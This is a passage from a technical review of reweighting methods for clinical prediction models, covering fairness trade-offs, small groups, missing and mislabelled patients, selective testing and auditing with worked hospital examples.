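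| Non-English speakers' rate divided by English speakers' | Before | After weighting by language |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high-pain patients found (equal opportunity) | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| Share of low-pain patients wrongly flagged | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 1.30 |

All three ratios were acceptable before weighting and none was afterwards. The new disparity favours the non-English speakers, partly because the model found fewer of the English speakers with high pain. It found 82% of them before weighting and at most about 74% afterwards, since the ratio is 1.35 and no rate can exceed 1.

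Only 229 patients, or 1.6%, did not speak English, and 120 of those had high pain. Each of the four test folds therefore contained about 30 non-English speakers with high pain, so one patient changes the rate in a fold by about three percentage points. That probably isn't enough to explain a jump from 0.91 to 1.35, but Davoudi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the ratios. The result is also odd because weighting adds no information about those 229 patients, yet the model became much better, relative to English speakers, at both finding their pain and avoiding false alarms. It is a good reason to be cautious about weighting a tiny group that had no problem before weighting, though it is weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

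Weighting by neighbourhood deprivation reduced the disparity between neighbourhoods but worsened the one by race. Without weights, the model wrongly predicted high pain 1.36 times as often for non-white patients as for white ones, and predicted high pain overall 1.22 times as often. With deprivation weights, the first ratio stayed outside the accepted range and the second moved outside it. Weighting by race reduced the racial disparity. Davoudi and colleagues suggest that weighting by deprivation changed the mix of other attributes, but they didn't test this. There were 2,434 non-white patients and over 4,600 in each of three deprivation groups, so this finding is less likely to be due to chance than the one from smaller groups, but the study covers a single health system and again gives no intervals.

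A broader comparison suggests that such damage is usually small. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, applied 11 fairness methods to five datasets with two protected attributes each, such as sex and race. When they used reweighing on one attribute, the gap for the other widened in 49% of 120 scenarios, about the rate expected if the weights changed it in a random direction. The widening was large and statistically significant in only 2.5% of scenarios. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* repeats the study's higher figures, an average of 57.5% and a maximum of 88.3%, but the average covers all 11 methods and the maximum comes from one that generates synthetic records.

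Chen and colleagues also report that damage was rarer when the two attributes were more positively correlated, meaning that people disadvantaged on one tended to be disadvantaged on the other. The pattern makes sense, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only five datasets, with correlations between just −0.07 and 0.10.

### When the group with the gap is the wrong group to weight

Weighting by the attribute that shows a performance gap can fail. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) constructed an example in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, based on a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the sexes hadn't helped, and later work found that the model was treating chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which men and women had in different proportions, as signs of disease.

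In the researchers' own X-ray data, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading shortcut was a pacemaker. The fluid and the pacemaker were either both present or both absent in 95% of training images from one sex and 80% from the other. In the test data, the two were not linked. The researchers built the same pattern into datasets of handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments.

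They then trained 306 models with four methods. Two methods used reweighting, either through group DRO or by resampling to give every group an equal share. The other two changed the model, either by giving each group its own output layer or by making the groups' internal features more alike. They tried 15 groupings with the reweighting methods and 12 with the others. Grouping by shortcut and outcome together worked best with reweighting, raising the AUC by more than 0.07 in some cases. Grouping by sex, or its equivalent in the other datasets, lowered the AUC in 10 of 16 experiments.

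The table shows why, using the X-ray labels. Its last two rows are averages over the four datasets and the two reweighting methods.

| | No weights | Balanced by sex | Balanced by pacemaker and disease | Balanced by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sex, pacemaker matches disease | 47.5% | 47.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
| One sex, no match | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 25% |
| Other sex, pacemaker matches disease | 40.0% | 40.0% | 22.9% | 25% |
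| Other sex, no match | 10.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 25% |
| Distance from the unbiased mix | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Accuracy in the worse-served sex | 70.5% | 69.4% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy gap between the sexes, points | 6.4 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Here it equals the average of log(25%/share) over the four rows. The sexes were already equal in number, so balancing by sex leaves the shortcut intact. Balancing by pacemaker and disease removes the link between them overall, but not within each sex. Pacemaker and disease status match in 73% of the weighted images from one sex and 36% from the other. Balancing by all three attributes also removes the link within each sex.

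Alloula and colleagues found correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 between how close a grouping could bring the data to the unbiased mix and how well the model then performed. These are less impressive than they look, because they in effect compare groupings that can weaken the shortcut with groupings that can't. Six of the 15 groupings have a distance of 0.527 from the unbiased mix, and the other nine are below 0.2.

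The evidence that grouping by sex does harm is weaker than the evidence that grouping by the shortcut helps. Under resampling, balancing two groups of equal size gives every record a weight of 1, so a change of target can't explain any loss. The one-point drop in accuracy is well within the variation between training runs. Most of the original gap between the groups standing in for the sexes came from the digits dataset, where it was 19 points, compared with 5 or less in the other datasets. The experiments cover only shortcuts, not groups that are rare or hard to predict.

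Before weighting by age, the hospital could still run a check based on this study. If predictions are worse for older patients, it can compare predictions for older and younger patients within the same clinic, or among those who had the same tests. If the gap disappears, the clinic or the missing tests are a better place to start than age.

### Crossing attributes and merging small cells

Post-stratification crosses age and income, so people who are both older and poor get their own weight. Crossing is worthwhile when a model performs worse for a combined group than its results for each attribute alone would suggest. For example, the unweighted pain model met Davoudi and colleagues' standard for sex and for language, but it identified too small a share of the high-pain patients among women who didn't speak English. There were only about 120 such women, so this may be chance.

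Weighting combinations of attributes seems to work well when there are few attributes and plenty of data. When Chen and colleagues based reweighing on two attributes at once, the largest gap between any two of the four resulting groups narrowed in 90% of 60 scenarios. The average reduction was 20% to 26%, depending on the measure, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Their datasets had between 7,214 and 48,843 records. The averages don't show whether the gaps narrowed because results got worse for the better-off groups.

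*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* grouped people by combinations of race, ethnicity and sex, and adjusted a model's predictions for those groups instead of weighting the training data. In one of its two cohorts, calibration error within groups fell by 22.3% and false negative rates by 11.3%, with no change in AUC. Using combined groups also worked better than treating each attribute separately. The study considered only groups that made up at least 0.1% of the population.

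Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. Two age bands, two income bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 40 cells, and the hospital's 800 older patients would be split among 20 of them. Suppose that, in the original records, ten of the 300 older higher-income patients belong to an ethnic minority whose older, higher-income members make up 2% of the population. If these ten have their own cell, each gets a weight of 20. A cell with n records and target share q adds (Nq)²/n to the sum of squared weights, where N is the total number of records. The ten patients therefore add 4,000, more than the 3,380 that all 500 older low-income patients add. The effective sample size falls from about 6,810 with the four-cell weights from the invented census table to about 5,770.

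Merging the ten with the other 290 restores the precision but reduces the ten's share of the total weight from 2% to 0.4%. It may be better to merge them with older low-income members of the same minority, if ethnicity predicts admissions better than income does. Raking can also keep the minority's total correct when its individual cells are too small to use.

No minimum cell size suits every case. Giorgi and colleagues' best results on Twitter data used at least 50 people per bin, and *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) plots results only for groups with at least 100 training records. The number of people with the outcome usually matters more than the total number in the cell. If two patients in a group of ten need an emergency admission, the model's false negative rate for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

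*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) warns that training a model to close noisy gaps between groups makes it fit chance differences and lose accuracy. It proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling variation can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. Suppose the model misses 40 of the 100 older low-income patients who need admission and 20% of the 520 other patients who do. The gap is 20 points and its 95% interval runs from about 10 to 30, so 10 points count. Suppose also that two of the ten minority patients need admission and the model misses one. The apparent gap is 27 points, but its interval includes zero, so none of it counts.

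A rule like this keeps noise out of the model, but a badly served group can go unnoticed as long as it stays small. The only real solution is to collect more records from that group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) adds that the bootstrap, a common way to compute confidence intervals by resampling the data, is unreliable for very small groups.

Crossing attributes also creates more small groups. In the simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, small groups with high outcome rates lost the most from reweighing.

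### Separately weighted models

The hospital could train a separate model for each group, with weights chosen for that group, rather than use one set of weights for everybody. Training only on the group's own records is usually a bad idea. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) found that models trained this way did worse than an ordinary shared model on almost every measure, because the groups were too small.

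Double prioritised correction keeps everyone in the training data but adds copies of people who belong to the chosen group and had the rarer outcome, such as Black patients who died in hospital. Researchers train 20 models, with between 0 and 19 sets of copies, and choose among them using held-out patients. A weighted version multiplies the same records' weights by 1 to 20 instead of copying them, and performs about as well. In predictions of five-year breast cancer survival, the weighted version raised the share of deaths among Asian patients that the model correctly predicted from 61.7% to 80.2%. Weights that balanced deaths and survivals across all patients made almost no difference for this group.

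Much of that gain may come from predicting death more often, because the weights shift the predicted odds, as in reweighing. If the model can distinguish members of the group, a weight of 20 on deaths raises the predicted risk from a true 10% to 69%. For patients under 30, the copied-records version lowered the average of accuracy among deaths and accuracy among survivors, because it wrongly predicted death for more survivors.

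Afrose and colleagues argue that groups need their own models because, in 16 of 24 comparisons, the model tuned to a group found more of that group's rarer outcomes than the alternatives did. But a model trained to predict an outcome more often in one group will usually find more cases there, and a lower decision threshold for that group might have achieved the same. They tried thresholds chosen for each group, but didn't choose them to match the tuned models' recall.

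Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, also train each group's model on everyone, but they weight outsiders by how closely they resemble the group. Members get a weight of 1. An outsider with features x gets

w(x) = min( [P(outside) / P(inside)] × [P(inside | x) / P(outside | x)], 1 )

A logistic regression estimates P(inside | x), the probability that someone with features x belongs to the group. Without the cap, the weight is the density ratio used to correct for covariate shift, with the group as the target.

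For a model of the hospital's older patients, the first ratio is 0.92/0.08 = 11.5. A younger patient whose diagnoses suggest a 2% chance of being older gets a weight of 11.5 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.23. One whose diagnoses suggest a 20% chance would get 2.9, which the cap reduces to 1. The cap prevents any younger patient from counting more than an older one, but like any trimming, it makes the match to the target less exact.

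The method brought little benefit in practice. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues predicted type 2 diabetes within five years for 477,558 people in UK Biobank, including 10,303 Asian participants. Separately weighted models for each ethnic group did about as well as one unweighted model with ethnicity as a feature. Without ethnicity, the unweighted model underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and other minority groups. The researchers measured benefit as the equivalent number of people per 10,000 whom a prevention programme would keep free of diabetes, after a deduction for false alarms. Among Asian participants, this benefit was 55 with ethnicity in the model and 23 without it. For lung cancer and neighbourhood deprivation, all three approaches performed about equally.

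Adding the group as a feature is therefore worth trying before training separate models. If the groups also need different coefficients for some features, a shared model can include those differences. *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* compared such a model with a fully pooled model and with separate models. The shared model with group-specific coefficients had the smallest disparities in 10 of 15 comparisons. In one of the others, separate models had a smaller gap between groups in the share of cases found, but the study attributes this to each model having less data to learn from.

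Separate models also require each patient's group at prediction time, whereas a single weighted model can work without it after training. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017), which studies using one classifier per group, notes that the law may restrict this, that group membership may be hidden and that the groups themselves may be ambiguous. The hospital, for example, knows every patient's age but not every patient's income. It would also need a rule for choosing a model when a patient belongs to several groups. Afrose and colleagues' method offers a 92-year-old Black patient one model by race and another by age. With separate models for patients above and below 65, predicted risk could also jump when a patient turns 65.

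*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns groups from the data, without requiring group membership, and trains a classifier for each one. It looks for groups whose members would get no better results from a shared model or another group's classifier. The learned groups need not match those a hospital or regulator cares about, so a classifier could perform well on average for its group but poorly for the older patients in it.

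## People missing from the data and outcomes recorded wrongly

Weighting reproduces a target population only if every group in the target has some records and the people in those records resemble the rest of their group in both features and outcomes. Choosing better groups can make the second condition more plausible, but it cannot add people or facts that the records lack. A hospital's remaining options depend on what is missing.

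### Groups with no records

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that has no records in the training data. Children are often missing from medical imaging data. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public datasets. In the 117 with enough age information, children made up under 1% of patients (4,558 of 489,743), compared with about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems.

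They then trained models on four sets of mostly adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, and tested them on healthy children aged 10 or under. The younger the children, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart. Errors were most common under the age of two, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, a hospital involved in the research. Children's hearts are larger relative to their chests, so a cutoff that suits adults is wrong for them. The children's X-rays all came from one hospital in Vietnam, which might have raised the error rate at every age but would not easily explain why it was higher in younger children.

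Among healthy adults, errors showed no consistent trend with age, so tests on adults would not have revealed the models' errors on babies. Giving the youngest adults more weight in training would not have supplied the missing information about babies' chests.

*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) distinguishes chance gaps, such as a small hospital happening to have no patients over 95 with kidney failure, from structural gaps, such as an adults-only clinic having no children. Waiting for more records or merging neighbouring cells can deal with a chance gap. With a structural gap, the model has to extrapolate, and the result depends on the model's form. If the oldest patient in the records is 89, a regression that is linear in age extends its line to a patient of 97, while a decision tree groups that patient with the oldest patients in the records.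 The records cannot show which prediction is more accurate.

A group missing from the training data does not always get worse predictions. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data, for eight combinations of dataset and attribute. They measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that the model found. Removing women from census data on income widened the gap from 8 to 21 percentage points, and removing them from a set of chest X-rays widened it from 1 to 6. In the other six comparisons, the gap changed little or narrowed, as expected if much the same rule works for both groups. Ceccon and colleagues could measure these gaps only because they had test records from the removed group.

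A hospital without such records should collect at least enough to test the model, and should not use the model on the missing group until then. A label stating whom a product is for does not replace a test. According to *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, only 28 of 149 AI medical devices labelled for use in children in 2024 had validation data that included children. Another 22 had data from adults only, and the remaining 99 came with no information on this.

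### Participants who differ from the rest of their group

Suppose 300 of the hospital's patients have heart failure, 200 of them younger and 100 older. Of the younger patients, 20% need an emergency admission, both in the records and in the population. The risk is 10% for fit older people and 40% for frail older people. Frail people make up 40% of older people with heart failure in the population, but only 10% of those in the records, because many cannot travel to the clinic. The older group's admission rate is therefore 13% in the records and 22% in the population.

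The table shows what happens to a simple model that uses the diagnosis but not age or frailty, so it estimates the same risk for everybody.

| Weights | Estimated risk | Error for younger patients, points | Error for older patients, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | −2.3 | −4.3 |
| Age | 15.4% | −4.6 | −6.6 |
| Age and frailty | 21.3% | +1.3 | −0.7 |

Age weights give more influence to older participants, whose records make them look healthier than they are. This doubles the error for younger patients, whose records were accurate. If the older participants' recorded rate had been above 20%, the same weights would have moved the estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. In a model that includes age, the error affects only older patients, who get an estimate of 13% whatever their weight.

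UK Biobank has this kind of selection, and *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) notes that it limits the predictive models researchers can build from the data. Associations between genes and outcomes may still hold in such a sample, as long as selection is unrelated to them after accounting for the measured characteristics. Similarly, a hospital model that used frailty as a feature could estimate both the 10% and the 40% risk correctly from an unrepresentative sample.

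Demographic weights may capture only part of the difference between participants and nonparticipants. In Stewart and colleagues' simulated drug trial, weights based only on age, sex, race and ethnicity generally led to smaller errors with unsuitable target populations than weights that also used clinical conditions. The errors were smaller because the demographic weights captured only part of what made the drug's effect vary, and so moved the estimate less. With a suitable target, they would presumably correct less of the error too.

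To produce the last row of the table, the hospital must know which of its patients are frail and how many older people in the population are frail. It might learn both by linking its data to social-care records, much as the participation weights for UK Biobank used census information on health. Each frail older patient would then get a weight of 12.5, and only ten of these patients have heart failure.

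If the population's frailty rate is unknown, the hospital can repeat the calculation under a range of assumptions (a sensitivity analysis). If between 30% and 50% of older people with heart failure are frail, the group's risk is between 19% and 25%. A hospital that calls every group with a risk above 15% would call this group anywhere in that range, but one with a threshold of 20% would need a more precise estimate of the frailty rate.

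### Tests that only some patients get

Sometimes the records cover the right people, but the hospital knows the outcome only for patients doctors chose to test. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) showed how selective labels can reverse a model's ranking.

Their model sees only a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart disease shows on an ECG and some does not. Doctors also know about symptoms and blood tests, so they investigate patients with suspicious ECGs and also patients whose ECGs look normal but who have other worrying signs. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill. For patients with a given ECG x,

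odds of hidden disease if tested = overall odds × a(x)/b(x)

a(x) is the chance of being tested for patients who have the hidden disease, and b(x) is the chance for those who don't. In the simulation, hidden disease was equally common at every ECG reading and accounted for 70% of all cases. The settings imply the following rates at the two ends of the ECG scale.

| | Least suspicious ECG | Most suspicious ECG |
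|---|---|---|
| Chance of a test, with hidden disease | 82% | 90% |
| Chance of a test, without it | 14% | 90% |
| Ill, among all patients | 35% | 56% |
| Ill, among tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Ill, among untested patients | 14% | 56% |

Patients with the least suspicious ECGs have the higher risk among those tested but the lower risk among those untested. A model can therefore estimate risk perfectly for the people in its training data and still rank everyone else in the wrong order. In the simulations, this reversal occurred only with both selective testing and disease that the ECG could not show.

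Schubert and colleagues then tried weighting each tested patient by (1 − e)/e, where e is the probability of being tested. These weights make the tested patients resemble the untested ones, at least on the information used to calculate e.

| Training method | AUC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the ECG | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the ECG and the other signs | 0.638 |
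| No weights, trained only on disease that shows on the ECG | 0.638 |

Weights based only on the ECG changed nothing. Patients with the same ECG got the same weight, and the model was flexible enough to estimate the risk at each ECG reading, so the weights cancelled, as age weights do in a model that fits each age group separately. When the weights also used the other signs, they were large for the few patients whom doctors had tested despite seeing none of those signs, and who therefore resemble the untested patients. The model itself still used only the ECG, so a hospital could extract symptoms from doctors' notes for training without needing them for later predictions. It would have to estimate the testing probabilities, however, which were known exactly in the simulation.

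Training only on visible disease ranked patients equally well. Its predicted probabilities were less accurate, since they left out the hidden cases.

A similar reversal occurred with real ECGs. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart. In that group, the models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the same models predicted major cardiac events within 30 days with AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478. Because the two sets of AUCs are for different outcomes, they don't prove that selective testing caused the drop.

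A comparison of training targets avoids that problem. Among the untested patients, models trained on different types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for cardiac events, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. But the angina model also tended to rank catheterised patients who had events below those who didn't, with an AUC of 0.402. Its training data presumably counted heart-attack patients as negative examples, so a high score would partly mean "no heart attack". The simulation is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the real data.

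The hospital cannot detect a reversal from results for tested patients alone, so it needs outcomes for some of the others. If the test is safe enough, the hospital could offer it to a random sample of the patients whom doctors would not have tested. It could also follow untested patients through linked hospital and death records. If it can do neither, it should use the model only for patients whom doctors have already decided to test.

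### Diagnoses that miss the disease

A hospital may record an outcome for every patient but get some of them wrong. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured this problem in 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, which tested their blood whether or not a doctor saw a need. Among participants whose results were in the disease range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

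Group weights cannot correct outcomes that were recorded wrongly. Suppose younger and older patices both have a true risk of 30%, but doctors have missed a quarter of the older patients' cases, so their recorded rate is 22.5%. A model that uses age as an input estimates 22.5% for older patients whatever the weights. A model that cannot tell the age groups apart estimates 29.4% for everyone without weights, 28.1% when the data are weighted to match the target population, and 26.3% when the two groups are weighted equally. Without weights, the younger patients' accurate records offset most of the error, and weighting reduces their influence.

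*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment that is consistent with this arithmetic. Mislabelling 25% of one group's positive medical images did no significant damage when a model could not easily identify the group from the image. Accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group as the groups became easier to tell apart.

Wrong labels can do as much harm as missing people. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the census data as low earners, the gap between men and women rose from 8 to 21 points, the same as when they removed women altogether. They suggest that leaving a group out of training may be better than using labels like these. The gap was smaller without the mislabelled group in six of eight comparisons, but five of those six differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

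Equalising recorded outcome rates helps only if the analyst is right about whose cases are missing. In UK Biobank, 57% of non-white participants with anaemia-range values had a record of the condition, compared with 36% of white participants. Anyone who assumed that doctors underdiagnose anaemia in minorities would have corrected in the wrong direction. Recording also varies within groups. Jeong and colleagues sorted participants with diabetes-range values by how likely they were to have a record of diabetes, based on age, recent contact with doctors and similar information. In the lowest tenth, 20% had a record, compared with 98% in the highest tenth. A single weight for each combination of group and outcome cannot correct for this variation.

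To measure the effect of the missing diagnoses, Jeong and colleagues trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on blood tests. They then used each model to select 10% of the undiagnosed people for testing. The models trained on diagnoses identified 23% to 29% fewer people whose blood test values were in the disease range. For diabetes, the whole difference arose among non-white participants, for whom the model trained on diagnoses identified 32% of cases and the model trained on blood tests identified 89%.

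That improvement required many more tests. The model trained on blood tests selected 74% of the undiagnosed non-white participants, compared with 26% for the other model. Under either model, only about 3% of those selected had diabetes-range values. The blood test is also an imperfect label, because South Asian and Black people may have higher readings at the same level of blood sugar.

The best remedy is to measure the outcome more accurately. Laboratory results from linked records can reveal some missed cases, and when Jeong and colleagues added people with positive blood tests to the recorded diagnoses, the models recovered part of the loss. A hospital can also measure the outcome in a random sample of patients. Jeong and colleagues tried two ways of using blood tests from a random 10% of the training participants. One was to train directly on the results, and the other was to use them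 to estimate who gets a diagnosis and rescale the predictions accordingly. Direct training did at least as well for all three conditions. However, their sample contained roughly 15,000 people, and a 10% sample of the hospital's records would contain only 1,000.

### Predicting only for people like those in the records

Studies often lose patients before learning their outcomes. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, simulated such losses in artificial data and in two real datasets, on diabetes and COVID-19. They hid the outcomes of 5% to 40% of patients (the "non-selected" patients) during training but kept everyone's features. The table shows how much lower the AUC was for the non-selected patients when the models used weights from KMM, a form of kernel matching, or KLIEP, which makes the weighted distribution as similar as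 possible to the target.

| Data | KMM, percentage points | KLIEP, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 51 | 56 |
| Diabetes | 16 | 15 |
| COVID-19 | 7 | 8 |

The artificial data exaggerate the problem. Chauhan and colleagues divided the patients along a randomly chosen line, assigned one outcome to each side, and selected only patients whose actual outcome differed from the one assigned to their side. Predicting the opposite of the assigned outcome is therefore always right for the selected patients and always wrong for the rest. Weights cannot correct this, because almost every combination of features occurs either only among selected patients or only among the rest. In the real datasets selection was partly random, so the gaps there are a better guide to the size of the problem. Even so, weighting with KMM did worse than no correction on the COVID-19 data.

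Their alternative, T-Net, makes no prediction for patients unlike those in its training data. One neural network estimates whether a patient would have been selected, and another predicts the outcome. If the first network classifies a patient as not selected, the patient goes to a clinician. A variant called MT-Net does both tasks in one network and worked better when data were scarce. On the two real datasets, T-Net's AUC stayed within 0.005 of the AUC for truly selected patients at every combination of selection rate and outcome rate. KLIEP's AUC differed by up to 0.080 on the diabetes data.

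T-Net uses the same prediction network as the uncorrected model. Its score is higher because the score leaves out the patients T-Net rejects, whereas the weighting methods had to predict for everyone. The higher score therefore does not mean that T-Net makes better predictions. A fair comparison would score all the methods on the patients T-Net accepts.

Refusing to predict may still be the right choice if the alternative is little better than guessing. It requires features for people outside the selected group that show who would have been selected. It also moves work to clinicians. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that it could deepen health inequalities if the rejected patients come from marginalised groups. In the heart-failure example, the rejected patients would mostly be frail older people, who most need the hospital's attention. The uncorrected model is also worth testing before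 it is restricted, because selection does no harm when the missing patients are easy to classify.

### An upper limit on the loss

If the hospital wants to use the model for everyone, it can ask how large the loss might be in the whole population. Many sensitivity analyses require the analyst to choose a limit on how strongly unobserved causes affect selection. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, object that such choices are ad hoc and can give limits too loose to be useful. They derive a bound from the records themselves:

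loss in the target ≤ average over the records of w(u) × φ(x, y, u) × loss

w(u) = p(u) / p(u | selected)

φ(x, y, u) = max over v of p(x, y | u, v, selected) / p(x, y | u, selected)

As before, x stands for a patient's features and y for the outcome. The letter u stands for causes of selection whose full distribution in the target is known, such as age, so w(u) is the ordinary sample weight. The letter v stands for the other causes, such as frailty. Among patients of the same age, φ is how common a kind of record is at the frailty level where it is most common, divided by how common it is overall, so φ is never below 1.

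The proof uses the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest term. Among people of a given age in the target population, the frequency of any combination of features and outcome is an average over frailty levels. Nobody knows how many people are at each level, but the largest term can replace the average as an upper bound.

Suppose the model predicts the recorded rate of 13% for older patients with heart failure, and the loss is the squared error. Then φ is 0.40/0.13 = 3.08 for patients who needed admission and 0.90/0.87 = 1.03 for the others. The group's loss is 0.113 in the records and 0.180 in the population, where 40% are frail. The bound is 0.318, slightly more than the loss of 0.313 if every older patient were frail, because it combines the admission rate of frail patients with the non-admission rate of fit ones, and no real population has both.

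Three assumptions are necessary. Selection must be unrelated to features and outcomes once all its causes are taken into account. Every kind of person in the target must appear in the records. The loss must never be negative, as with squared error and logistic loss. The hospital also needs the target's average and variance for every variable that might affect selection.

To find the remaining causes, Liu and colleagues fit a selection model that makes the weighted records match those averages, then keep the variables that clearly contribute. The search can find only variables in the records, so it would miss the symptoms in the ECG study if nobody had written them down. The bound also doesn't correct outcomes that were recorded wrongly.

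Liu and colleagues tested the bound on All of Us, a US research programme with more than 600,000 participants. They treated 255,612 of them as the target population and simulated selection by characteristics such as income and insurance, using prediction tasks on which selection made a noticeable difference. Within a small tolerance, the bound was at least as high as the true loss in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the next best method, weighting by the known causes alone. On average, the bound was too high by 0.06 in logistic loss, while the weighted estimate was too low by 0.01. Weighting was therefore more accurate on average, but it underestimated the loss more often. The bound was also imprecise because its effective sample size was only about one twenty-sixth of the number of records.

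A more realistic test used MIMIC-IV, a dataset from a single Boston hospital, as the selected records and All of Us as the target. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound came close to the actual loss and did much better than the weighting methods. For deaths in hospital, All of Us lacked the data to check the result. The bound was therefore checked on only two tasks, and All of Us participants are volunteers who may differ from the US population.

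When there are few records, some kinds of people may be missing by chance, which can make the bound too low. This is a particular problem for small groups, and Liu and colleagues leave separate bounds for them to future work. In the heart-failure example, the value of φ for admitted older patients depends on four admissions among ten frail people.

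## Checking a reweighted model

A hospital that has trained a model on weighted records needs a baseline to check whether the weights helped. The baseline should be a second model trained on the same records and features without weights. The hospital should train each model several times, as in the pilot, and test both on the same patients. It should also tune them separately, since a penalty that suits one may not suit the other.

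The hospital must not use the test patients' data to choose the weights, the cap on them or the decision threshold. All of a patient's records belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. The hospital should also choose the groups, the measures and the target population before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick the combination that makes the new model look best.

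### Each group's results before the gap

The table compares two invented models. As before, 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones need emergency admission, and older patients make up a quarter of the population.

| | Unweighted model | Weighted model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients' admissions found | 70% | 71% | +1 point |
| Younger patients' admissions found | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
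| Gap | 10 points | 4 points | −6 points |
| Missed per 10,000 people, older | 150 | 145 | −5 |
| Missed per 10,000 people, younger | 75 | 94 | +19 |
| Missed per 10,000 people, all | 225 | 239 | +14 |

The gap has fallen by more than half, but five of the six points come from the model doing worse on younger people. The weighted model finds five more admissions among older people but misses 19 more among younger ones, so starting a report with the gap would make the change look like a success.

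The gap in benefit between groups can narrow even when people are selected at random. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated sending a random 5% of people to a diabetes prevention programme, the difference in benefit between white and Asian participants shrank, but false alarms left both groups worse off.

Absolute results can also show an improvement that the overall figure hides. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* measured error with a Brier score, the squared difference between predicted and actual survival, averaged over time. Training with group DRO, which concentrates on the worst-served group, lowered the score for Black patients from 0.367 to 0.197. Scores rose modestly for white and Asian patients, and the overall score stayed at 0.287.

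### What 40 cases can show

The audit table treats its percentages as exact. Suppose the hospital's real test set has 200 older patients, 40 of whom needed admission, and the unweighted model missed 12 of them. The false negative rate is 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40) = 0.072

or 7.2 percentage points. A 95% interval calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from 18% to 45%. The other 160 older patients don't narrow it, because they provide information only about false alarms.

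One patient out of 40 is 2.5 percentage points, so this test is too small to measure the one-point gain in the table. When two models make predictions for the same patients, only the patients on whom they disagree provide evidence about which model is better. If the weighted model misses no admissions that the other found, it must find six that the other missed for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.03), because five gives p = 0.06. The smallest improvement the test can detect is therefore six patients, or 15 percentage points.

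Comparing the two age groups is also hard because the test set is small. With 115 admissions among the younger test patients, a measured gap of 10 points has an interval from about −6 to 26. The true gap would have to be about 24 points for the hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, the hospital would need about 290 admissions in each group. Getting that many in the older group would take about 1,450 older test patients, nearly twice as many older patients as the hospital has in all its records.

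*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the group's size, the interval and the smallest detectable difference alongside the raw gap. If a group is too small to support a conclusion, the report should describe its results as unresolved rather than fair. Meanwhile, the hospital can look for other evidence, such as whether the model relies on a test that older patients rarely get.

A small group's percentages may be based on very few people. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) audited an early-warning system whose test data included 42 people of unknown gender. The system found 67% of those who had the outcome, with an interval from 44% to 88%, and one fairness adjustment raised the figure to 72%. The published rates imply that only 18 of the 42 had the outcome, so the increase amounts to one more person found. The adjustment also raised false alarms from three to ten.

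With more than two groups, the gap between the best and worst results has a further problem: sampling noise makes it too large on average. Suppose five groups have 40 cases each and the model truly misses 30% in every one. Some group will be lucky and another unlucky, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is about 17 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all the common summaries they examined. They propose using the variance between groups instead, because its bias has a simple form:

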